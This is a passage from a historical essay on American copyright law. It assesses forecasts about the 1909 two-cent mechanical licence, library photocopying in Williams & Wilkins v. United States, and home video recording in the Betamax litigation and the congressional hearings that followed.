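Congress had set its bills aside until the ruling. When hearings resumed in March 1908, most committee members accepted that composers should have some right over rolls and records, but they disagreed about whether it should be absolute. Senator Reed Smoot asked the rival trades to settle the matter among themselves. Songwriters, piano makers and talking-machine companies agreed on a universal royalty. Everyone except the talking-machine companies accepted a rate of two cents, which those companies thought too high for cheap records. The Senate rushed the bill through a night session on 3 March 1909, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed it the next day, his last in office.

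The licence worked as follows.

1. The owner of a song copyrighted after 1 July 1909 had the exclusive right to put it on rolls and records, and could refuse everybody.
2. Once the owner made a roll or record, or let somebody else make one, any other manufacturer could make "similar use" of the song without permission.
3. The owner had to file a notice of this use with the Copyright Office. An owner who didn't could not sue anyone for recording the song.
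4. The new manufacturer notified the owner by registered mail and paid two cents for each roll or record it made, whether or not it sold. The owner could demand a sworn report every month.
5. If a manufacturer ignored a demand for payment for thirty days, a court could add up to three times the royalty owed.

The new right did not cover older songs. White-Smith had copyrighted Geibel's songs in the 1890s, so roll makers could keep using them without paying.

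In its report, the House committee expected two cents to equal about 5 per cent of the manufacturer's price, which it called a reasonable royalty and an adequate return for the composer. It also expected the licence to prevent a mechanical-music trust. One earlier bill had set the fee at 5 per cent of the maker's receipts, and another at 10 per cent of the retail price. By choosing a flat sum with no provision for review, Congress in effect assumed that prices would not change much. Former Representative Washburn, who had introduced one of the percentage bills, wrote in 1926 that the royalty clause was a "makeshift" needed to get the law passed.

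### Rolls, records and sheet music after 1909

None of the warnings of 1906 accounted for the collapse of the player piano. It first became more popular, and by the early 1920s more than half the new pianos that American factories made were players. In 1926 a single company produced 10 million rolls. Then radio and better phonographs displaced player pianos in the home, and the Depression ended most of the trade. By 1955 that company was the last roll maker left, and it sold about 200,000 rolls, according to Henn's study for the U.S. Copyright Office.

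Americans bought about 27.5 million records in 1909. Sales boomed after the First World War, fell by more than 90% between 1921 and 1933, and recovered to about 200 million a year by 1954.

Sheet music sales kept growing while *White-Smith* was in the courts, which counts against de Koven's prediction for those years. Paul leaves open whether piano rolls contributed to the growth. The publishers' forecast that machines would displace printed music was half right. By the 1950s recordings earned far more than sheet music, but most of the displacement came later and was caused by the phonograph and radio.

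Sousa's claim about amateurs was also half right. American piano production peaked around 1909 and had fallen by about nine-tenths by 1932, though the Depression explains part of the fall. Singing around the parlour piano became less common. But amateurs did not disappear, and school bands spread quickly in the 1920s with Sousa's encouragement. Nobody counted amateur musicians before and after mechanical music spread, so a more exact verdict isn't possible.

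His warning about composers assumed that the machine companies would go on paying them nothing. Congress gave composers a right to royalties in 1909, so the warning cannot strictly be tested, but the years before the Act provide limited evidence. Composers believed that "Love Me and the World Is Mine" had sold at least 100,000 records when the law gave them no right to a royalty. Songwriters still kept writing, since they could sell the sheet music.

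### What became of the two cents

The fee stayed at two cents until the end of 1977. Consumer prices had risen more than sixfold by then, so two cents was worth about a third of a cent in 1909 money. The fee was also a ceiling, because manufacturers could use the licence instead of agreeing to pay more. On the cheapest records, companies bargained publishers down to 1¼ cents a side. Sidney Wattenberg, a lawyer who wanted the licence abolished, wrote in 1957 that he could not recall a copyright owner ever getting more than two cents.

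The committee's prediction that the fee would be about 5 per cent of the manufacturer's price held up much better than the fee's buying power. Ernest Meyers, a lawyer who defended the licence, calculated in 1957 that the four cents due on a popular two-song record came to about 10 per cent of the manufacturer's price, or 5 per cent a song. Both calculations imply a manufacturer's price of roughly 40 cents, so songwriters were getting the predicted share of a product whose price had barely risen in almost half a century.

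Other details of the Act worked out less well. The licence covered the tune but not the lyrics, and by the 1920s buyers wanted rolls with the words printed on them. Publishers charged an extra ten cents or more for the lyrics. In 1930 roll makers complained to Congress about paying 12 cents in royalties on a roll that sold for 32 cents. The Act also exempted operators of coin-operated machines from paying for public performances unless the venue charged admission. Because of that clause, jukebox operators paid songwriters nothing for performances until 1978.

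Britain avoided some of this by setting the royalty in its 1911 Act at 5 per cent of the retail price and letting the government revise the rate after seven years. The government raised it to 6¼ per cent in 1928. American reformers tried repeatedly to abolish the licence between 1925 and the 1940s. Burkan, by then a lawyer for the songwriters' society ASCAP, told Congress that the licence was unconstitutional. In January 1931 the House voted to end it, but the full Senate never took up the bill.

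Congress finally raised the fee in the 1976 Act, to 2.75 cents or half a cent a minute, whichever was larger, and set up a tribunal to adjust it. By 2023 the rate was 12 cents a song. Adjusted for inflation, the two cents set in 1909 would have been nearly 70 cents by then. *Copyright and the Music Marketplace*, a U.S. Copyright Office report from a study begun in 2014, described the rules for licensing songs as outmoded. Congress has since adapted the licence to streaming.

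Songwriters increasingly earned their living from public performance. An 1897 statute had given them a right to payment for it, but they had no practical way to collect from every restaurant and dance hall. In 1914 the composer Victor Herbert and others founded ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, to collect for them. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled in Herbert's suit against a New York restaurant, in an opinion by Holmes, that a restaurant had to pay for its music even though diners bought no ticket. Radio then made the right far more valuable. Ralph Peer, a music publisher, wrote in 1957 that copyright owners spent thousands of dollars persuading companies to record their songs, partly because recordings brought in performance royalties. Schleiffarth had said much the same about piano rolls half a century earlier, and his forecast proved more accurate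 than Sousa's.

Songwriters did not receive even the full two cents. Before 1932 publishers usually passed on a third or less of what they received for recordings. The songwriters' standard contract raised the share to half in 1939.

### Would Aeolian have won its monopoly?

The danger was real. The contracts covered a large part of the industry, and Paul notes that Aeolian's rolls worked only on its own machines, so rival manufacturers would have had no popular songs for their instruments. Mostly IP History records that about ten years after the Act, the Federal Trade Commission investigated Aeolian over price-fixing and other practices and ordered it to stop. This is some evidence of how the company would have used an exclusive right.

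Other evidence suggests that the monopoly would have been smaller and shorter than O'Connell feared. At the hearings, witnesses disagreed about whether the contracts would survive a defeat in the Supreme Court. Even if the contracts had survived, they would not have covered records, and new publishers could have signed with anyone. In December 1908 the makers agreed on standard roll sizes, which would have made it harder for Aeolian to use songs to sell its own pianos. A 35-year contract signed in 1902 would have run until 1937, by which time the roll business had nearly disappeared.

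Experience abroad supports the same conclusion, though the evidence comes from a witness with an interest in the matter. Peer said that publishers in most countries outside the English-speaking world had always been free to grant exclusive recording licences, but that by 1957 none did so for commercial records. However, continental publishers also bargained through a single bureau, which Peer said had in effect a monopoly of its own.

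The American record industry is weak evidence on whether the licence prevented monopoly, because the industry became concentrated even with it. In 1954 seven firms out of about a thousand had 85 per cent of sales. Opponents of the licence argued in the 1950s that it had increased concentration, since a big company could wait for a small one to find a hit and then record the song with a more famous singer. Meyers replied that there had been three record companies in 1909 and there were now several hundred. Both arguments rely on a guess about how the industry would have developed without the licence.

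The legal scholars whom the U.S. Copyright Office consulted were more cautious than the industry's lawyers. Benjamin Kaplan of Harvard declined to recommend anything until somebody had investigated how the music business worked. Ralph Brown of Yale leaned towards abolishing the licence because Congress could always step in again later, and said he would like to see "how the unrestrained market would work". Congress kept the licence, so the monopoly forecast cannot be tested.

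## The photocopier and Williams and Wilkins v. United States

The 1909 Act gave piano-roll makers a two-cent licence but gave libraries nothing similar, although the Library of Congress was already letting readers photograph its collections. The omission mattered little while copying was slow and expensive. A judge who had practised law in the 1930s recalled paying about two dollars a page. The Xerox 914, which copied onto ordinary paper at the push of a button, came out in 1959. By the spring of 1972, according to Time's *The Law* column, the world had more than 600,000 photocopiers making 30 billion copies a year.

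Librarians had expected a legal dispute over photocopying. In 1957 the director of the National Library of Medicine told its board that the coming years would probably bring "a test of the issue in the courts". The test began in February 1968, when Williams & Wilkins, a family-owned medical publisher in Baltimore, sued the United States.

### Two libraries and four journals

The lawsuit concerned two government libraries in Bethesda, Maryland. One served the staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, and the other, the National Library of Medicine, supplied libraries across the country. The findings of fact in the Court of Claims' *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973) describe how each worked.

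The NIH library bought two copies of each of the four journals in the case, for an agency with more than 12,000 employees. Staff could request a free photocopy of any article and keep it. In 1970 the library filled 85,744 requests, totaling about 930,000 pages. It spent $86,000 on photocopying that year and about $85,000 on journals. The National Library of Medicine received about 127,000 loan requests in 1968 and filled about 120,000 of them with photocopies that requesters could keep. About 12 per cent of its requests came from companies, particularly drug companies.

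Both libraries made only one copy per request, usually of no more than 50 pages, and would not copy a whole issue. The National Library of Medicine also refused most requests for recent articles from 104 widely available journals, including the four in the case, unless a government library was asking. But any number of people could request the same article, even on consecutive days.

The journals were *Medicine*, the *Journal of Immunology*, *Gastroenterology* and *Pharmacological Reviews*. Each had between 3,100 and 7,000 subscribers, who paid $12 to $44 a year. In 1968 *Pharmacological Reviews* made a profit of $1,154.44, and Williams & Wilkins kept $115.44 of it under its contract with the medical society that owned the journal. Earlier defenders of copyright had warned that writers would stop writing, but these journals did not pay their authors, and the worry was that publishers would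 stop publishing.

Williams & Wilkins wanted a royalty of two cents a page. In 1967 the National Library of Medicine stopped copying the company's journals for a month, then resumed and counted the pages it copied over 90 days. The royalty for those 90 days would have been $250 to $300, or about $1,000 to $1,200 a year. The company's taxable income in 1967 was $589,000. The library's director called the royalty a "surprisingly small sum", but the government would not pay.

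### Breyer, Tyerman and Nimmer

Legal scholars were already arguing about how much copyright publishers needed. In 1970 Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later wrote Supreme Court opinions on copying technology, published "The Uneasy Case for Copyright" in the *Harvard Law Review*. He predicted that abolishing copyright in books would hurt publishers less than they feared. The original publisher would have the market to itself until a rival could get an edition into the shops. Rivals might also hold back, knowing the first publisher could respond with an edition so cheap that neither would make money. Breyer thought nobody had proved that publishers needed copyright, so the case for it in books rested on uncertainty about what abolition would do. He recommended keeping copyright but not extending it.

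Barry Tyerman replied in the *UCLA Law Review* in 1971 that photographic reprinting had made copying so fast and cheap that the head start was worth much less than Breyer supposed. A copier could also wait to see which books sold and reprint only those, leaving the original publisher to pay for the failures.

The United States kept copyright, so neither forecast can be tested. Tyerman was probably right about the head start. The economist Stan Liebowitz agreed with him in *The Impact of Reprography on the Copyright System* (1981), citing how quickly publishers had brought out the Watergate tapes. Breyer also opposed copyright for computer programs, arguing that companies were writing plenty without it. Congress explicitly protected programs in 1980, so that argument could no longer be tested either.

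The most quoted forecast came from Melville Nimmer, a UCLA professor who wrote the standard treatise on American copyright. Time reported that he had suggested "the day may not be far off when no one need purchase books". In the treatise, Nimmer was discussing what would follow if courts allowed readers to photocopy whole works for private use, since anyone could then borrow a book from a library and copy it. Time left out that condition, so his argument against the rule read as a prediction about the photocopier.

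The prediction was wrong. American courts never clearly settled whether readers could legally copy whole books, and in practice little stopped library users from doing so. Yet people copied a few pages at a time. When the librarian Basil Stuart-Stubbs surveyed 41 Canadian university libraries in 1971, the average copy from a Canadian book was 7.7 pages long. At ten cents a page, a 300-page book would have cost $30 to copy, and the reader would have got a stack of loose sheets.

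Journals were more exposed because the average article was only about ten pages long and a reader often wanted just one article from an issue.

### The trial judge's inference

In February 1972 the trial judge, James F. Davis, ruled that the government had to pay. He could not identify a specific sale that the publisher had lost to the libraries, but he reasoned that people requested the copies as substitutes for the articles, so each requester was a potential subscriber or at least might have paid a royalty. He inferred that the publisher had lost some subscriptions, "perhaps small" in number. There was evidence of two cancellations. One subscriber had decided that photocopying cost less than subscribing, and the other had cancelled partly because library copies were available.

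He also forecast a "vicious cycle" that boded ill for medical publishing. Preparing a journal for printing accounted for 50 to 65 per cent of its cost, and that expense stayed the same however many copies the publisher sold. If some readers cancelled, the publisher would have to spread it over the rest and raise the price, which would drive away more readers.

### The majority demands proof

In November 1973 the full Court of Claims reversed the ruling by four votes to three. Judge Oscar Davis, who was not the trial judge, wrote the majority opinion. He said that harm was "a matter of proof", and that the publisher had relied on what its chairman called "general business common sense". An expert hired by the government found that the journals were growing. The table gives figures for 1959 and 1969, except for *Pharmacological Reviews*, whose figures start in 1964.

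| Journal | Subscriptions at start | Subscriptions in 1969 | Income at start | Income in 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Medicine* | 2,800 | 5,400 | $23,000 | $65,000 |
| *Journal of Immunology* | 2,600 | 4,700 | $38,000 | $185,000 |
| *Gastroenterology* | 4,100 | 7,000 | $108,000 | $244,000 |
| *Pharmacological Reviews* | 2,600 | 3,100 | $22,000 | $25,000 |

The company's taxable income rose from $272,000 in 1959 to $726,000 in 1966, then fell to $451,000 in 1968. The government's expert concluded that photocopying had not hurt the company and might have helped it.

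These figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show what sales would have been without photocopiers. According to the court's findings, national spending on medical research rose from about $160 million in 1950 to $2.7 billion in 1970. With that much new money, journals could have lost many sales to copying and still grown. The majority noted that the company had grown faster than the gross national product, rather than comparing its growth with research spending, and Judge Philip Nichols asked in dissent why the majority had not used the gate receipts of the National Football League.

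Before the case, statements from the publishing industry and the federal government had each supported the opposing side. In 1965 the managing director of the American Book Publishers Council told Congress that most library photocopying probably replaced note-taking or borrowing rather than buying. In 1966 a federal handbook on office equipment warned government staff that photocopying was "beginning seriously to affect the sale of published works".

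The majority predicted that without photocopies, researchers would take notes, wait for the library's copy or "simply do without". A survey at the University of British Columbia supports this. Asked what they would have done without a photocopier, 72 per cent of respondents said they would have copied by hand, 19 per cent would have given up, 6 per cent would have bought the material and 4 per cent would have torn out the pages. Answers about what people would have done are unreliable, and Liebowitz warned that library groups had commissioned the study that reported these. But even if the survey greatly undercounted buyers, they would still be a minority. For a journal with 3,000 subscribers, losing even a few buyers could matter.

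The majority also predicted that medical science would be "seriously hurt" if the copying stopped. The publisher agreed, but it had not asked for the copying to stop, and the Court of Claims had no power to order the government to stop. The majority worried that in a later lawsuit a publisher could ask another court for an injunction against a university library. Nichols replied that judges could refuse an injunction that would do more harm than good. The publisher lost, so the forecast of harm to medicine cannot be tested.

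The opinion's most accurate insight is in a footnote, where the majority mentioned a suggestion that publishers could already charge more for subscriptions sold to libraries that did a lot of copying. After the trial ruling, Williams & Wilkins had offered to accept a yearly fee based on the number of pages each journal published, which amounted to much the same thing, but the government had refused.

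### The dissents

Chief Judge Wilson Cowen, dissenting in *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States*, thought the majority had asked for the wrong kind of proof, since earlier cases required only potential harm. He argued that the company's total income was irrelevant because the four journals were a small part of its business. Two of the journals had lost a few subscribers between 1968 and 1969, and *Gastroenterology* and *Pharmacological Reviews* had recently lost money. A company employee had testified that some journals had failed in recent years and that the company thought photocopying had played a role. Cowen feared that rising costs and a few lost subscribers could cause more journals to fail.

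Nichols made the more famous prediction. He expected people to read the ruling as meaning that "a copyright holder has no rights a library is bound to respect", and added, "We are making the Dred Scott decision of copyright law", alluding to the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling that Black people had no rights that white people were bound to respect. He thought the decision would lead libraries to abandon their self-restraint and would encourage "unrestricted piracy".

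Nichols was wrong about what the ruling would mean, as Congress limited library copying within three years. There is no way to test how libraries would have behaved without those limits. The majority correctly called its decision a "holding operation" until Congress acted.

### A tie, a statute and a clearing house

The publisher appealed to the Supreme Court, which split four to four in February 1975. Justice Harry Blackmun, a former lawyer for the Mayo Clinic, took no part; the Mayo Foundation had supported the libraries in the lower court. The tie left the lower court's judgment against the publisher in place but set no precedent, and the justices published no reasons. Seven years after the suit began, other publishers and libraries still did not know what the law was.

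Congress answered part of the question in the 1976 Copyright Act. Section 108 lets a library that is open to the public or to outside researchers make one copy of an article for a reader's private study, as long as the library does not profit from it. The section bars "systematic" copying but allows libraries to supply one another, provided that no library receives so many copies that they substitute for a subscription. It sets no number for how many copies that would be.

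The number came from the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which Congress had set up in 1974. CONTU helped librarians, publishers and authors agree on guidelines. In one calendar year, a library could request up to five copies of articles that a given journal had published in the previous five years. A library that wanted a sixth was expected to subscribe or pay. The guidelines did not cover older articles, on which publishers had less to lose because few of them kept back issues in stock.

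Publishers also needed a way to collect payment. The trial judge had suggested something like the songwriters' society ASCAP, but the majority had doubted that it could work without legislation. In 1978, as the new Act took effect, publishers and some large users opened the Copyright Clearance Center. Each publisher set its own fee for copying an article. Companies and libraries reported what they had copied and paid the Center, which kept 25 cents a copy and passed on the rest.

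The Center started badly. Liebowitz reported that only 335 of the more than 3,800 publishers it invited had joined after 21 months. Users were reporting 14,750 copies a month, and the Center needed 85,000 to break even. Nobody checked the reports. Of 832 locations that registered in 1978, only 198 reported any copying. Only one of the ten biggest drug companies had registered, and it reported no copying, although the industry had been a heavy user of the National Library of Medicine.

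Liebowitz called the Center's viability uncertain and thought a Canadian version "most improbable". He was right that an honour system would fail, but wrong to doubt that the Center would survive. From 1983 it sold companies annual licences, with fees based on surveys of their copying, and publishers sued some of the companies that did not pay. By the early 2010s the Center was paying copyright owners well over $100 million a year. Canadian writers and publishers founded a collective in 1988. Many universities later left it, and in 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the collective could not force them to pay its tariff.

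### How a publisher can profit from copies it does not sell

In 1979 the Canadian government asked Liebowitz to study how photocopying affected copyright owners. He accepted that some photocopies replaced purchases, but he also described an exposure effect, in which people who could take an article home would read journals they had previously ignored, and some might later subscribe. His main contribution was to examine how copying affected the price of the original. Car buyers pay more for a model with a good resale value, so the manufacturer indirectly gets some of the second owner's money. Liebowitz argued that publishers could similarly earn money from photocopies through the price of the original, which he later called indirect appropriability.

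Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $5 for a journal. Without photocopiers, the publisher prints 1,000 copies and takes in $5,000. Now suppose 500 of them buy the journal, and each makes one photocopy and sells it for $5 to one of the other 500. A buyer who can get $5 back will pay $10 for the original. The publisher still takes in $5,000 but pays for printing only 500 copies.

This works because every buyer in the example makes the same number of photocopies. Real subscribers make different numbers. A doctor with a journal at home might copy nothing, while a library's copy of the journal might serve dozens of people. Liebowitz therefore gave a second example, slightly simplified here.

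1. A journal costs $1 and has about 1,000 subscribers, one of which is a library. The library gets a photocopier, and ten individuals cancel. The publisher loses $10.
2. Those ten now use the library's copy, which is worth 50 cents to each of them, or $5 in all.
3. Other people who never subscribed start using the journal too, and this is worth another $3.
4. If the library's budget reflects what its readers want, it will pay up to $8 more for the journal. The publisher's income is then down by only $2.
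5. The publisher prints ten fewer copies. If each costs 60 cents to produce and post, it saves $6, so its profit rises by $4.

The publisher must be able to charge the library a separate price. If everyone pays $1, the publisher loses $10 but saves $6, leaving it $4 worse off. If it charges everyone $9, it keeps the library but loses nearly everyone else.

The result also depends on the numbers in the example. Liebowitz cites two studies in which the costs that vary with the number of copies were 26 and 39 per cent of the total. If the $1 price roughly covers the total cost, the publisher saves between $2.60 and $3.90 by producing ten fewer copies, and the gain shrinks to between 60 cents and $1.90. Without the $3 from new readers, the publisher loses money. Photocopying can therefore be harmless in theory, but evidence is needed to establish whether it was.

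### The evidence from library prices

If Liebowitz was right, publishers should have started charging libraries more as photocopying spread. He compared prices in 1970 and 1978. For 54 journals published outside Canada, the average ratio of the library price to the individual price rose from 1.26 to 1.66. For 20 Canadian journals it rose from 1.23 to 1.36, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

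The Canadian result does not fit the theory well. Librarians had named the scholarly titles in that group as the most heavily used and photocopied, yet their ratios seem to have changed least. Liebowitz expected them to catch up, because a manager at the University of Toronto Press had told him that the press was about to move towards the American ratio, which he put at close to two. An earlier American study had also found that the share of journals with more than one price stayed at about 36 per cent between 1969 and 1973.

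Liebowitz returned to the subject in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985 with better evidence. According to his summary in *Economists' Topsy-Turvy View of Piracy* (2005), publishers began charging libraries more than individual subscribers soon after photocopiers became popular in libraries, and the journals that people copied most had the biggest gaps between the two prices. That comparison is the most persuasive evidence, because a general rise in library budgets would not explain why the gap was wider for heavily copied journals. It doesn't settle the matter, since people probably copy most from the journals they read most, and a library would pay more for those even without a photocopier.

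Other economists eagerly took up the idea. By 2005, Liebowitz was complaining that they saw gains from unauthorised copying "in every nook and cranny of the economy", and he accepted some of the blame. He had never claimed that copying helped sellers in even a large minority of cases. Indirect appropriability works only if some of the copy's value reaches the person who bought the original. In addition, either all buyers must make about the same number of copies, or the seller must be able to charge heavy copiers more.

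Liebowitz mainly criticized a model that the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine used to argue that creators could manage without copyright. They assumed that people sold their copies at a market price, so the money flowed back to the first seller. Liebowitz pointed out that libraries did not sell photocopies that way, and that strangers swapping music files paid each other nothing.

### More journals, higher prices

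The president of Williams & Wilkins blamed photocopying for the death of two of its journals. He predicted that if it continued unchecked, many more would "either go out of business or be published under government subsidy". As an interested party, he had a reason to exaggerate, and he was wrong about closures. In a survey of 403 established journals, their publishers launched nearly six new titles for each one they closed from 1971 to 1977. The growth continued, and a report for the publishers' trade association counted about 28,100 English-language peer-reviewed journals in 2014. All four journals in the lawsuit were still publishing fifty years after the ruling.

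Sales per title were weaker. Subscriptions to a sample of American society journals grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year between 1958 and 1968, about as fast as the number of scientists with doctorates. Between 1969 and 1973, US circulation fell slightly for commercial, society and university publishers, and foreign sales made up the difference.

Personal journal subscriptions then fell from nearly six per American scientist in the mid-1970s to fewer than three by the mid-1990s, according to the information scientists Carol Tenopir and Donald King. They also found that the average price of an American scientific journal rose from $39 in 1975 to $284 in 1995. Inflation alone would have raised it to about $110.

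This is very close to the vicious cycle the trial judge predicted, in which readers cancelled, publishers raised prices and more readers cancelled. He was half right, because the cycle did not ruin publishers as he expected. Libraries could not easily cancel journals their researchers needed, so they paid the higher prices. In 2010 the science and medical division of Elsevier, the largest journal publisher, made a profit of £724 million on revenue of about £2 billion. Williams & Wilkins did well enough for the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer to buy its parent company in 1998.

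The majority was also half right. It correctly predicted that publishers would not suffer serious harm, but its reason was that few readers would buy what they could no longer copy. The remedy in the majority's footnote seems to be mainly what protected publishers.

Photocopying cannot explain all of the price rise. Journals got longer, and fewer companies owned them. The economist Mark McCabe found in 2002 that mergers between biomedical publishers had raised prices. Prices also kept rising after readers moved online and stopped using the photocopier.

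### Texaco, and who paid

The law developed differently for company libraries. In 1985 the American Geophysical Union and other publishers sued the oil company Texaco, which employed several hundred research scientists. To keep the case manageable, the two sides agreed to focus on one of them, Donald Chickering, who had photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* in his files. Texaco at first had one subscription to the journal and later increased this to three.

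The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the publishers by two votes to one in 1994. The majority thought the evidence of lost subscriptions was weak on both sides. They gave more weight to the loss of licence fees, since Texaco could have paid the Copyright Clearance Center. The Court of Claims had rejected this kind of reasoning as circular in 1973, because a publisher loses a fee only if it had the right to charge one, and that was the question the court had to answer. The Texaco majority recognised the problem, but said that judges could count fees from a licensing market that already existed or was likely to develop. Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, still thought the reasoning was circular.

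The 1994 ruling changed what judges had to predict. In 1973 a publisher had to show that copying would reduce its sales, but after the ruling a publisher with a working licensing scheme could point to lost licence fees instead. The Copyright Clearance Center, which had looked close to failure in 1979, had helped create this provable harm by offering licences for its members' work. Texaco settled in 1995, paying more than $1 million and agreeing to take out licences. It continued its research, which is some evidence that a royalty would not have crippled medicine in 1973, though an oil company could afford one more easily than a hospital library.

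University libraries mostly paid for photocopying through their subscriptions. The Association of Research Libraries, which represents the largest in North America, found that its members spent 192 per cent more on journals and other serials in 2000 than in 1986 and bought 7 per cent fewer of them, while general prices rose by 57 per cent. Part of the extra money was a fair price for photocopies that library users valued, and part was extra that publishers could charge because each journal has only one seller. No study has cleanly separated the two.

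The same libraries bought 17 per cent fewer books in 2000 than in 1986, which hurt university presses and the scholars in history and literature who depended on them, though they had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The shift towards journals had begun much earlier. Between 1969 and 1973, American academic libraries typically increased spending on journals by 62 to 89 per cent, depending on their size, and on books by only 3 to 15 per cent. Liebowitz took this as a sign that photocopying made journals more valuable to readers, which may well be true. Nobody in the Williams & Wilkins case predicted that book publishers would lose out.

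Taxpayers also paid, because universities recover part of their library costs from the overheads on federal research grants, many of them from NIH. The publisher's president was therefore partly right about government subsidy. In 1967 the National Library of Medicine could have obtained its copies of his company's articles for about $1,100 a year.

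## The video recorder and home taping

The U.S. Copyright Office expected home video recording long before most Americans could afford it. In 1961 the Register of Copyrights told Congress that new devices would probably let people copy televised films at home, and advised against using copyright to stop this copying. In 1971 Barbara Ringer, the assistant register, told a House subcommittee that nobody could control recording in private homes, though she expected much more bootlegging of films once video recorders were freely available. Congress rewrote the copyright statute in 1976 but included no clear rule on home video recording.

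Sony started selling the Betamax in the United States in November 1975. It could record one channel while its owner watched another, and a timer let it record while nobody was home. In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony, four retailers, an advertising agency and one Betamax owner, William Griffiths. They asked for damages and an order to stop sales of the machine. Griffiths was a client of the studios' own law firm and had agreed to be a defendant. He had hoped to build a library of tapes, but it cost too much, so he was recording over old ones.

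### Six predictions and Judge Ferguson's answers

The two studios conceded at trial that the Betamax had not yet caused them any measurable financial loss, and both had done very well in 1978. Their case rested on predictions of future harm, but their witnesses could not say when the harm would start or how many machines it would take to cause it. Ferguson (1979), in *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of America*, answered each prediction separately.

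1. The studios said that people who kept tapes of films would not watch them again on television or at the cinema. Ferguson replied that few people would pay for a large library at about $20 a tape, and that the studios could sell better recordings themselves. Universal was already selling *Animal House* on videodisc for $15.95, uncut and without advertisements.
2. The studios feared that ratings companies would miss people who recorded a programme, so advertisers would pay less. Ferguson cited testimony that Nielsen, a ratings company, could already detect a Betamax recording in its sample homes.
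3. They predicted smaller audiences for live television because people would be watching tapes. Ferguson found no factual basis for this. People might play their tapes when there was nothing else they wanted to see.
4. They predicted smaller audiences for reruns. Ferguson pointed out that broadcasters paid more for reruns of programmes that had drawn a large audience the first time. Sidney Sheinberg, the president of Universal's parent company, admitted under cross-examination that the studios' argument was inconsistent.
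5. They predicted smaller cinema audiences. Ferguson said that someone who erased a tape after one viewing had nothing left to compete with a later cinema release. He added that cinemas offered a social occasion, a larger screen and better sound.
6. They predicted that advertisers would pay less because viewers would skip the advertisements. Ferguson thought this too tedious for most recordings, since a viewer had to sit through the broadcast with a finger on the pause button or guess where to stop fast-forwarding.

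Ferguson ruled for Sony on every point. He held that recording free broadcasts at home for private use was fair use, and that Sony would not be liable even if it infringed copyright. He also said he would have refused to ban the machine even if Sony had been liable.

All six predictions assumed that a large share of the country's 75 million television households would buy a machine that then cost about $875. Ferguson counted this among the studios' speculative assumptions, but it was the one they got right. His doubts about how people would use the machine were better founded. Testimony from Lew Wasserman, the chairman of Universal's parent company, supported those doubts. Wasserman had said that people who forecast the doom of entertainment businesses "have historically been wrong".

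### Two surveys of Betamax owners

Each side had paid for a telephone survey of people who already owned a video recorder, almost all of them Betamax owners. Field Research interviewed 805 people for the studios in June and July 1978, and Crossley Surveys interviewed 998 for Sony that August. Both firms found that most owners mainly recorded programmes to watch once, later, a practice known as time-shifting.

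| Subject | Field, for the studios | Crossley, for Sony |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tapes | 31.7 | 25.2 with broadcast recordings |
| Time-shifting | 75.4% recorded for this purpose at least half the time | 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed |
| Keeping tapes | 55.8% had a library of ten or fewer | Owners did not plan to rewatch 57.9% of the programmes they had viewed |
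| Fast-forwarding through advertisements | 56.1% did it sometimes, rarely or never | Owners did it in 24.6% of playbacks |

Crossley also found that 81.9 per cent of owners watched at least as much regular television as before, and that 83.2 per cent went to the cinema as often as they had. The studios offered no contrary evidence.

Ferguson misread one of these figures when he wrote that only 25 per cent of owners fast-forwarded through advertisements. Crossley's figure was a share of playbacks, not of owners. Just over four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court majority copied his sentence into a footnote in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). In Field's survey, 44 per cent of owners skipped advertisements more often than "sometimes", so skipping was probably more common than either court realised. The prediction about advertisers deserved a better answer than that skipping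 was tedious.

Both surveys also described people who had spent close to $1,000 on a new device. One owner who testified carried his Betamax on trips in a padded suitcase. Nobody knew whether later buyers would behave like these early ones.

### Congress hears the forecasts

In October 1981 a federal appeals court reversed almost all of Ferguson's ruling. It held that home taping of copyrighted programmes was infringement and that Sony was liable, told the trial court to choose a remedy, and suggested a royalty might be suitable. Within two days members of Congress had introduced bills to exempt home taping, according to Wallace's briefing paper for Congress, *Copyright Law* (1982).

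The studios' allies proposed a different bill, which also protected people who taped at home but would have made manufacturers and importers pay a levy on recorders and blank tapes. A federal tribunal would have set the rate and divided the money among copyright owners. The bill would also have let copyright owners forbid shops to rent out films and records.

Jack Valenti, the president of the Motion Picture Association of America, argued for this bill before a House subcommittee on 12 April 1982, asking for a share of the revenue from the video cassette recorder (VCR). In the most famous line of his testimony, he said the VCR was to film producers and the public as the Boston strangler was to "the woman home alone". Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* reprints long extracts from the testimony.

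Some of Valenti's claims were specific enough to check. He said that eight out of ten films did not recover their cost in cinemas, so producers depended on later income from television, cable and recorded tapes. He predicted that the VCR would leave those markets "decimated, shrunken, collapsed" and that investment in films and programmes would "surely decline". He cited a Japanese estimate that 30 to 35 million American homes would have a VCR by 1990. Poorer households, he said, would not be able to afford one and would suffer most as free television got worse.

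Eugene Kummel, chairman of the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, predicted that most people would leave the advertisements in their recordings and that sponsors would keep paying. He had an interest too, since his agency later supported Sony in the Supreme Court.

The Reagan administration's witnesses were more cautious. In *Legislation on Compensation to Copyright Owners for Home Video and Audio Recording*, delivered on 24 June, Rose (1982) gave the Justice Department's view that the harm to film owners was unclear. Time-shifting might enlarge audiences and raise advertising income, while skipping advertisements and building tape libraries might reduce the value of copyrights. Rose advised Congress to consider delaying a video levy until it had better evidence. But he supported giving owners control over rental, because a rental shop in effect competed with the studio.

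Bernard Wunder of the Commerce Department, who testified at the same hearing as Rose, called the case for a video levy "not proven". Annual sales of recorders had risen from 30,000 in 1976 to 1.36 million in 1981, much as sales of colour television had grown in its early years, so he expected any effects of home taping to grow. He wanted the Copyright Office to study the question for a year and thought the delay would do little harm to anyone. He also raised what turned out to be the right question, whether the market might solve the problem without a new law.

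### Gordon on market failure

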